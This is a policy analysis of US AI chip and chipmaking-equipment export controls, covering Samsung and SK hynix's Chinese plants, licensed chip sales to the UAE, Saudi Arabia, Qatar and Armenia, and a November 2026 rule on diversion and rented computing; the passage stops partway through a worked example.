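South Korea's two memory companies once had a much better position in China than their government's export controls alone would have secured. Samsung makes 40% of its NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi and 30% of its NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. All three plants depend on American machines, especially for etching.

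When BIS restricted equipment for Chinese factories in October 2022, it let the Korean companies keep importing what they needed for a year. In October 2023 it replaced that permission with validated end-user status, which covered a wider list of equipment and had no expiry date (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), so the companies could plan several years ahead.

BIS ended this arrangement on 29 August 2025. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) calls it a "Biden-era loophole", although the validated end-user programme dates from 2007. In the rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), BIS gave the companies until 31 December. It expected 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would take 495 hours in total, or about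 half an hour each. This estimate excludes the main burden on the companies, which is the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal.

Commerce said in August 2025 that it would license equipment to keep the existing plants running but did not plan to license any that would expand or upgrade them. It then issued annual licences for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. The permission had gone from one year to indefinite and back to one year, with stricter limits on what the equipment could be used for.

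Samsung and SK hynix did not leave China. Demand from AI data centres has made older types of memory very profitable. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* found that China's share of the two companies' output was about the same as before the controls. Samsung put 68% more money into its Xi'an plant in 2025 than in 2024, and SK hynix roughly doubled its investment in Wuxi. Reuters reported that both companies had spent two years testing Chinese-made tools as substitutes for American ones. Both denied the report, saying they had done no testing that breaks US rules. If the companies did switch, the stricter licensing would have given Chinese toolmakers two of the industry's most demanding customers.

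The dispute over SK hynix's Dalian site shows how the annual system works in practice. The company finished a second cleanroom there in 2023 but has not filled it with machines. In August 2026 the Korean press expected equipment to arrive within the year and raise the site's capacity by half. In November the Commerce Department was still holding up the licences, according to a Reuters report cited in TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). SK hynix argues that filling a room it has already built is not an expansion. Commerce has neither accepted that argument nor formally refused the licences.

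SK hynix can also offer investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York State and wants the profits from Dalian to help pay for them. Solidigm executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August and had rewritten the applications with the officials' help. The Treasury would also have to waive its restrictions on American investment in China. At the same time, the company was negotiating its ordinary maintenance licence for 2027.

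*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment and cooperation it needs, and that Chinese state media are already using the dispute to encourage Seoul to resist. The warning is fair, but BIS has a reason to limit expansion. Making more memory in Dalian would add chipmaking capacity inside China, which a Chinese government could one day seize or put pressure on. The weakness of the present arrangement is that nobody knows whether the limit is a security rule or a negotiating position.

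The Korean government could do little when the status ended, because BIS had granted it to companies rather than to the country, and Korea had never adopted equivalent controls in exchange. The MATCH Act might help, because the bill as introduced exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from its mandatory denials. The empty cleanroom in Dalian might count as part of an existing factory, but BIS could still refuse the licence under its own policy.

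### When users rent the computing power

Matching control lists works best when physical goods cross a border. Kim, a Korean export compliance specialist, points out that people can now get much of the value of an AI chip remotely, without anyone shipping it. A Korean engineer in Seoul can train a model in a Texas data centre, for example, and an American colleague can do the same on servers in Seoul.

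Neither US nor Korean law clearly covers an engineer who only sends commands to a remote cluster and never sees how the system works. Under the EAR, a company may need a licence if it "releases" controlled technology to a foreign person, which usually means letting that person inspect or receive it. Korean law mainly covers active steps such as sending documents, training someone or giving technical guidance. A Korean company with data centres in the United States must comply with both sets of rules, which may classify the same remote session differently.

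Kim proposes that both governments control the amount of computing a user consumes over time. He compares two organisations that each have 100 H100s. One runs a two-day experiment, using at most 4,800 GPU-hours, while the other trains models almost daily for six months and could use over 400,000. A rule that counts chips treats them alike. He suggests allies could have higher limits, which data centres would enforce automatically by checking each user's identity and recording their use. He also wants a joint working group to agree on standards for those records.

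The November 2026 rule has since moved American law closer to Kim's system, but its threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers measures capacity, not hours of use, so Kim's two clusters, at 1.6 million TPP each, would both be far below it. The rule also makes it harder for South Korea to match American controls, because South Korea would now need a legal basis for restricting rented services as well as listed goods. Kim's system would be more precise, but data centres would have to record who uses each chip and for how long, and companies may not want to give those records to two governments.

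## Agreements that led to chip sales: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Armenia

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Armenia have received large numbers of chips after signing agreements with the United States, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department promised Qatar up to 300,000. In each of the first three cases, an American official had to issue a licence after the signing before any chips could ship. Most of the licences went to single companies: G42 in the UAE, Humain in Saudi Arabia and Firebird in Armenia.

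| Country | What the governments signed | What Commerce or BIS did | Limit | First chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Framework, May 2025 | Licence for G42, November 2025; new rule, July 2026 | Equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s; since July 2026, no number for approved buyers | Announced May 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Memorandum and partnership, November 2025 | Licence for Humain, the same week | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Announced December 2025 |
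| Armenia | Memorandum, August 2025 | Licences for Firebird, November 2025 and February 2026 | About 50,000 chips in total | Data centre opened August 2026 |
| Qatar | Partnership deal, November 2026 | Promised to authorise exports | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | None announced yet |

### The UAE: a licence first, then a status

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which is only a few paragraphs long, states that the United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. The governments planned to set up a working group within 30 days, but did not give a number of chips, name any buyers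 or set a date for a licence.

G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, would build the campus with American partners. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, estimated that the campus's 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (Combs, 2025, *UAE chip deal*).

Two months later no chips had arrived, and the two sides were still trying to get them moving (Combs, 2025, *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*). Security terms were probably one cause of the delay. ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia could get licences until they accepted rules that directly restricted China's access.

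On 19 November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", in the words of the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. News reports often shorten this to 35,000 chips, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that the limit is an amount of computing power. The difference is large. A GB300 uses Nvidia's B300 processor, which has a TPP of about 56,000. If officials count one B300 for each GB300 and convert by TPP, the limit is

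35,000 × 56,000 = 1.96 billion TPP,

which G42 could use up with 35,000 of the newest chips or with about 120,000 H100s. Commerce has not published its conversion method, but TPP is the measure BIS uses for AI chips elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the whole country at 790 million TPP over three years, so this one company received about two and a half times the old national quota.

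Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). That was almost a year after the framework and nearly six months after the licence. He said the first 200 megawatts of the campus would come online "very soon". In June the developers expected the first phase to start operating before the end of 2026 (TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)).

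The November licence did not cover enough chips to fill even that first phase. Heim's estimate implies about 2 kilowatts per chip, and Humain's newest order in Saudi Arabia implies about 3, so 35,000 chips would need roughly 70 to 110 megawatts. G42 would soon need permission for more chips, unless American tenants brought chips under their own licences.

#### The rule of July 2026

BIS went much further on 10 July 2026, when it moved the UAE out of country groups D:4 and D:3 (the list for chemical and biological weapons) and into A:5 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

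Membership in Country Group A:5 normally removes the licence requirement based on destination for AI chips, as it does for Germany, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE. For the weaker chips in category 3A090.b, it named the UAE in the licence requirement. For the stronger chips in 3A090.a, it announced that it would keep enforcing a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. It was otherwise enforcing that requirement only for riskier destinations and Chinese-owned buyers. An ordinary company in Dubai that wanted H100s therefore still needed a licence.

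The exemption is for buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. An exporter can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Some listed buyers can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that covers certain military items, satellites, and equipment for oil, gas and civil nuclear power.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
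|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 (with G42 Cloud) and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
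| Other state-owned companies, government contractors and private firms | No | No | Not applicable |

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This procedure is lighter than the one for validated end users, in which the Departments of Defense and Energy also vote. Approval does not override the EAR's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users.

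BIS expected the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications, 25 hours of paperwork and $950 a year. These savings are a poor measure of the rule's importance, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

#### What happens on 6 April 2027

In the explanatory part of the rule approving G42 and Core42, BIS writes that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status, but it does not define a US company. Export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how seriously to take it. Becoming a US company could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority to an American owner, or placing the most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board.

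The regulation itself, however, has no exception for a company that has become American. A note under the list ends the approval automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Since only the regulation amends the EAR, G42 should probably assume that it will lose its approval unless BIS acts. Becoming American might still help, because the approvals of the eight US companies have no end date, but BIS would have to move G42 to their part of the list.

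G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, Bloomberg reported in September. The company told EnterpriseAM only that it already has substantial American ties and keeps assessing its prospects. A sale could damage its business. G42 offers governments "sovereign AI", meaning computing they can use while keeping legal control of their data, but American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that US companies hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch". June Park, a political economist quoted in a second EnterpriseAM article, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company.

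The date may give Washington a chance to check for leaks to China before renewing the approval. It also creates something to bargain over at each renewal. EnterpriseAM suggests the administration may also want a share of the company, like the one it took in Intel. The UAE has some leverage too, since Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own part of G42, and Emirati funds are investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

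### Saudi Arabia: a licence in the same week

Saudi Arabia signed its agreement and received its licence at almost the same time. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House on 18 November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, the agreements reached there built on $600 billion in Saudi investment commitments from May. One was an AI memorandum that "gives the Kingdom access to world-leading American systems", as AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, quotes it.

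The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The State Department's list of its contents, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), begins with "the supply of advanced semiconductors". In a single statement that day, Commerce announced the licences for G42 and Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns, with identical limits for each company.

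AGSI found so little detail in the public wording that the visit could have seemed to produce only agreements to make more agreements. But Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first shipment on 29 December, only 40 days after the licence (Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025)). The Emirati announcement came 170 days after an identical approval. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the UAE's approval depended on a special secure computing environment, which may account for some of the difference.

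Humain has kept buying chips. Systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain added 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, to its plans with Nvidia. Of that, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. These plans still depend on US export approvals (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

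The company has said it will need 400,000 chips over four years, more than eleven times its first allowance. It has no general status that would let it import them without further licences. Park describes Saudi access as a licence that Washington can revoke and that "may be ephemeral", though the chips already in Riyadh will probably stay there.

### Qatar: a large number without a unit

The US Commerce Department announced its deal with Qatar on 23 November 2026, eight days after Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration. The department has "agreed to authorize" exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies run.

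Commerce announced that it had already authorised the sales to G42 and Humain, and that it would authorise sales to Qatar. Qatar is in country group D:4, so exporters need a licence unless BIS gives Qatar an approved list like the UAE's.

It is also hard to tell how much computing power the deal covers, because Commerce named no chip model for Qatar and did not use the word "equivalent". The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) describes the deal as larger than the Saudi and Emirati approvals of 2025, which is certainly true of the number of chips. But QAI's 100,000 chips would amount to about 1.6 billion TPP if they were H100s, less than G42's first licence, and 5.6 billion if they were B300s. Nvidia will also release more powerful models before 2028, and the announcement does not settle whether each of those would count as one chip toward Qatar's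 total.

### Armenia: one company, two licences

Armenia obtained American AI chips before it had any agreement about them. In 2024 the Biden administration licensed 64 H100s for a state university project, after more than six months of negotiations. Hakob Arshakyan, a former member of parliament who took part in the negotiations, told Bloomberg that launching the project then took more than a year because nobody in Armenia had built such a data centre (PAN.am's *Bloomberg* (2026)).

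The much larger project belongs to Firebird, a San Francisco company whose founders are of Armenian origin. ServerNews reports that Firebird and its partners asked in early 2025 for permission to buy Nvidia chips, months before Prime Minister Pashinyan and Trump signed the August 2025 memorandum. BIS granted the first licence that November, for a $500 million first phase.

In February 2026, Vice President JD Vance visited Yerevan, and Firebird announced a second licence, for 41,000 GB300 chips (Firebird (2026)). This raised the planned total to about 50,000 chips and the cost to $4 billion. Pashinyan said the memorandum would "bring to life the megaproject".

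Firebird opened the data centre in the town of Hrazdan on 8 August 2026, exactly a year after the signing. Armenia's chips so far are only a small part of what BIS has licensed. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) lists the first site at 6,144 B200 chips and 15 megawatts. RFE/RL's Armenian service reported only that the site had more than a thousand chips at opening (Լազարյան, *Հայաստանում բացվել է Firebird-ի Արհեստական բանականության գործարանը*). Firebird aims for more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, which is more than its announced licences cover. It has reserved a fifth of the computing power for Armenian researchers, government bodies and start-ups, and will sell the rest to foreign customers such as the American company Perplexity AI.

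These licences did not change Armenia's status under the EAR. In June 2026, when tens of thousands of chips had already been licensed, the Armenian government was still asking for a better status. A second Armenian company that wanted chips would have to apply for its own licence. A better country group might not have let Armenian companies buy chips without a licence, since the UAE got one a few weeks later and most Emirati companies still need licences.

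The chip licences don't cover the transfers of technology that chip design requires. A data centre mostly needs hardware, which crosses the border once, but an engineer in a Yerevan branch office needs a continuing supply of software, files and know-how from headquarters. Under the EAR, a company that sends controlled technology to its own foreign branch is exporting it. Zorian of Synopsys described this gap to Armenpress.

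By June 2026 the US government had taken one step in this area, granting an advanced technology licence to Microchip Technology, an American chipmaker, according to Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry. The ministry said Hayrapetyan credited the licence to consistent work by both governments. As with the Firebird licences, Washington approved a named company without changing Armenia's export-control status.

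### What Washington asks in return

Commerce attaches similar security conditions in all three Gulf countries. It listed them most clearly for Qatar: requirements on physical access, on remote access, and on know-your-customer checks. Each of them closes a different way for a Chinese user to get at the chips:

- **Physical access** rules are meant to stop people from removing chips from the building. They usually involve guards, locked rooms and records of every chip, so that an inspector can count what is there.
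- **Know-your-customer checks** come before a customer gets an account. The operator finds out who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do.
- **Remote access** limits apply after that, to everyone who logs in from elsewhere, including the operator's own engineers.

In the UAE, G42 calls its version the Regulated Technology Environment. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) refers to a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access. The phrase is a diplomat's description and does not refer to a published standard.

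The US government also wants American companies to run much of the computing. When the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, its computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE's list includes eight American firms and two Emirati ones. Two thirds of Qatar's chips are for American-run sites, and Firebird is an American company. American operators are easier for BIS to supervise because their staff and assets are within reach of US courts, and the revenue also goes to American companies.

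The Gulf states also promise to invest in the United States. In the May 2025 framework, the U.S. and UAE governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there, which the UAE wanted. Soon afterward, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba described "dual investments" in his statement on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, links the chip access in the July rule to the UAE's reaffirmed commitment to match its spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's partnership fits the same White House policy of pairing easier exports with investment, according to Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed*.

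The announced totals are hard to take literally. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Abu Dhabi visit counts $200 billion in new deals and a pledge of $1.4 trillion. Commerce values its economic partnership with Qatar at $1.2 trillion or more, which is over five years of Qatar's GDP. Actual projects are smaller. Core42, for example, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, EnterpriseAM reports. Together, the two sites' capacity is less than half that of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, although MGX has also invested in American AI companies.

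### Who checks, and what the public can see

BIS monitors compliance in the Gulf and keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities on suspicious shipments. Park says it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement, and therefore thinks the Emirati system may be more "legible" to Washington.

BIS's usual inspections are only partly suited to this job. An officer can visit a building and count servers, but would need the operator's customer records and logs to find out whether a Chinese company rented those servers through a firm in a third country. Commerce requires G42 and Humain to report, but has not published how often they must do so or what the reports must include.

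Few of the terms are public. The UAE's list and its conditions are in the EAR because BIS needed a rule to create them, but BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so the list does not show which sites receive chips. The public record for the November 2025 licences is a statement of a few paragraphs, and for Qatar it is a press release. American law restricts what BIS can reveal about individual licences, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets. Governments negotiating their own agreements therefore cannot look up what their neighbours accepted, and outside researchers cannot check whether the conditions are strict.

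### Did the agreements cause the sales?

Officials in all four countries present the chips as a result of the agreements, but they negotiated those agreements and have an interest in saying so. The sales could also have happened because these governments were investing in the United States, buying its weapons or helping its diplomacy, or because American companies wanted to sell to them. The four cases differ enough to test some of these explanations.

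Signing an agreement did not guarantee easier access to chips. Malaysia signed a trade agreement and its buyers still faced tighter rules, while Armenia got 64 H100s in 2024 without a memorandum. BIS has also authorised Firebird to export chips to Kazakhstan, where the company has secured 125 megawatts of power (BIC Magazine's *Firebird opens the region's largest AI factory and announces global expansion*). In these cases, having a trusted American applicant seems to matter at least as much as the country.

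The contrast between the UAE and Saudi Arabia is the best evidence that defence ties mattered. Both had promised large investments, and both received the same licence on the same day in November 2025, but eight months later only the UAE got a better status. BIS justified this in the rule by saying that the UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and has good export controls. Only India shares that defence status, and India is also in A:5. The Wall Street Journal also connected the approval to Emirati help in the war, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). Much of the rule concerns military goods and missile controls, which a measure aimed only at data centres would not need.

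Defence cannot be the whole explanation, because the UAE had its special status for more than a year before it received the first licence. Defence also does not explain the agreement with Armenia, which is not an investor like the Gulf states. Peace diplomacy seems to have mattered most in Armenia's case. According to PAN.am, people involved in the talks told Bloomberg that Trump's team had promised to authorise Nvidia exports to help bring Armenia towards an American-brokered agreement with Azerbaijan. If that is right, the memorandum recorded a promise that the two sides had made for other reasons.

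Companies also pushed for these sales. During the Saudi visit, Humain announced plans with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 chips in Riyadh and a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's "deep partnership with Elon and xAI" had brought that opportunity to the kingdom (Fortune (2025)). Nvidia also intends to invest in Firebird. An American seller, an American tenant and a foreign government may all be seeking the same licence, and no public record shows whose request influenced the decision.

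Critics suspect that the Trump family's business interests influenced the Emirati case. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family venture, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. When BIS wrote in its July rule that it would look favourably on MGX's applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats said they would investigate if they won Congress, which they did. So far the public evidence shows a conflict of interest, but not that it changed a licensing decision. The war, the investments and the security terms would also explain the decision, and the documents that might settle the question are not public.

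The agreements probably helped by giving officials a forum for settling security terms, without which the Gulf licences seem to have been stuck, and by giving the White House an occasion to announce results. They did not decide which partner got the most favourable treatment. A partner that copied the UAE's framework word for word, but lacked its military role and investment funds, would have little reason to expect the UAE's list.

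### Objections to the sales

The most common objection is that China will benefit. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, Mattone (2026) reports that critics fear the UAE's new computing power could be rented to Beijing. The Emirati and Saudi governments have both had close links with Chinese technology. Park notes that G42 has sold its stakes in Huawei-related business. However, other Emirati funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

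In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, answered the critics in Combs (2026) by saying that physical and digital safeguards remain in place under an assurance agreement between the two governments. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the November 2025 approvals partly because they set a regulatory precedent for exports of this kind. But the safeguards matter more now because the licence-free list has no limit on quantity. Under a licence, BIS could stop approving new batches if it became suspicious. For G42, it now has to wait until April 2027 or change the rule, which it can do quickly.

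Another objection is that American companies will move their computing abroad, and there is already some evidence of this. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, planned to begin using Saudi data centres within weeks of the Humain licence. Its chief executive told Semafor that "the biggest uncertainty" had gone (*Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). Humain had also just led a $900 million investment in Luma, so cheap power was not the only reason for the choice. About 60% of the capacity Humain added in October is for one American customer.

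Supporters respond that Gulf data centres can serve some people faster than data centres in the United States can. Commerce says the Abu Dhabi campus is within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population. This argument is weak for training AI models, since a developer can train a model far from its users. Supporters also point to the matching investment, which is supposed to build data centres in the United States for each one abroad. That argument depends on whether the promised money pays for projects that investors would not have built anyway, and no agency has published a way to check that.

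The war with Iran has added a risk that the original framework did not address. Strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE in March 2026, and in September Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it helped American intelligence. Security rules on access and customers don't protect data centres from missiles. Park thinks it is valid to ask whether a site's exposure to attack should affect how many chips it gets. Construction has continued, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute points out that Ukraine has kept expanding its computing infrastructure under constant attack.

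Objections to secrecy are harder to answer because secrecy also affects the other debates, by preventing both critics and supporters from showing whether the safeguards work. Confidentiality is reasonable for a company's prices or a building's security plan, but less so for the general conditions, such as what share of the computing Chinese-owned tenants may rent or what counts as a matching investment. BIS published the UAE's list of buyers without any obvious harm to them, and could publish the general conditions too.

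## Diversion and rented computing: the limits set by the November 2026 rule

A chip that the United States allows into a partner country can still end up being used by a Chinese company. Someone may ship it on to China, which is called diversion, or a Chinese customer may use it over the internet while it stays in the partner country. Guards and locked rooms protect against diversion but not remote use. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against both. The rule affected Malaysia, Singapore and Israel, even though each had signed a document with Washington that might have led it to expect better treatment.

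### How many chips go on to China

Estimates of AI chip smuggling rely on indirect evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known one for CNAS in June 2025, using press reports and other traces of the trade. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their estimate covers the year before the large Gulf sales began.

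Much larger figures circulated in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports the suspicion that an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, helped to divert $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It also cites unnamed sources who speak of 1.5 million smuggled GPUs. Both figures are allegations, and they cannot describe the same chips, because that would mean a price of $5,000 each, when a data-centre GPU sells for roughly $30,000. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 250,000 GPUs, so the 1.5 million figure, if it is right at all, must include many other sellers.

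The amounts in court records are smaller but firmer. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, roughly 5,000 chips, in about eight months. Other cases began as unproven accusations. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, in connection with about $2.5 billion of servers bought by a company in South-East Asia. They allege that the three conspired to pass servers on to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

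Guilty pleas establish only a minimum for the amount of smuggling, because they cover only what investigators found and could prove. The median CNAS estimate is more than 25 times the amount in the Texas case, and nothing in the public record shows how much of that gap is actual smuggling and how much is error in the estimate.

Trade statistics do not show how many chips were diverted to China either. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China. Many others stayed in data centres in the region, including some that American companies run and some that sold computing power to Chinese customers.

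### Renting instead of buying

Renting looked safer than smuggling to Chinese companies because it appeared to be legal. In October 2023 BIS required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country. Companies generally understood this to cover chips that a Chinese firm bought through a foreign subsidiary, but not time it rented on someone else's chips. BIS's old advice that cloud computing is not an export supported this interpretation.

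BIS did little to correct that understanding. On 31 May 2026, it issued guidance telling genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR that they did not have to stop their existing activities (BIS, 2026).

Rented computing is even harder to measure than smuggling because no hardware crosses a border. Data centre operators know how much computing they rent and to whom, but until November 2026 BIS had no general rule requiring sellers to collect this information. The new rule is partly a way to get it. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now regards remote access as a form of diversion that raises the same concerns as shipping a server to China.

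### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The central provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know the chip is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 list has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

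The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that operators in allied countries can still buy American chips, but their suppliers need a licence once Chinese customers exceed the threshold. BIS decides these applications case by case and, for now, allows no licence exceptions.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so an exporter cannot escape the requirement by avoiding proof. The provision applies to the chips in category 3A090, except for separate high-bandwidth memory, to the servers in 4A090, and to related software and technology.

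BIS did not translate 12 million TPP into hardware. The National Law Review did, rounding up to the first whole unit that goes over the limit:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
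| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so it allows fewer chips with each new generation. At the 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip implied by the Gulf projects, 223 B300s would need less than one megawatt, compared with 200 megawatts for the first phase in Abu Dhabi. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which this rule replaced, was more than twice as large as the current limit.

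Even so, a company could do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, which calculate nearly as fast as H100s. A customer with 757 H100s could supply that many GPU-hours in a little over five months. Leading developers now use far more computing power than that, so the threshold would slow a Chinese company at the frontier much more than one trying to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024.

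#### Linked sites and changes of use

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot get under the limit by treating each building separately. Sites count as linked if a digital connection lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Large cloud companies routinely run their sites this way, so for them the threshold may apply to a whole region or more.

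The requirement also continues after delivery. If a data centre buys its chips lawfully and later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold, BIS counts the change as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved or changed owner. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier must warn the buyer about this requirement when it sells chips without a licence.

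An operator cannot rely on its equipment having a low share of American content, because the *de minimis* rule does not help a seller who knows that the chips inside will serve a restricted data centre.

#### What the rule leaves alone

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products for shoppers or videos for viewers. The computing must be used only for that purpose, and BIS requires an online report. A Chinese shopping company that also used the chips to train a chatbot at night would lose the exemption.

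The new provision also does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent an amount of computing from a data centre in Texas that would require a licence if the data centre were in Norway. American authorities can inspect a building in Texas more easily, but BIS's security argument, that adversaries might train dangerous models, applies wherever the chips are.

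### A data centre with mixed customers

Suppose that a data centre in Norway has 2,000 H100s and rents them to four customers.

| Customer | H100s | TPP | Does it count? |
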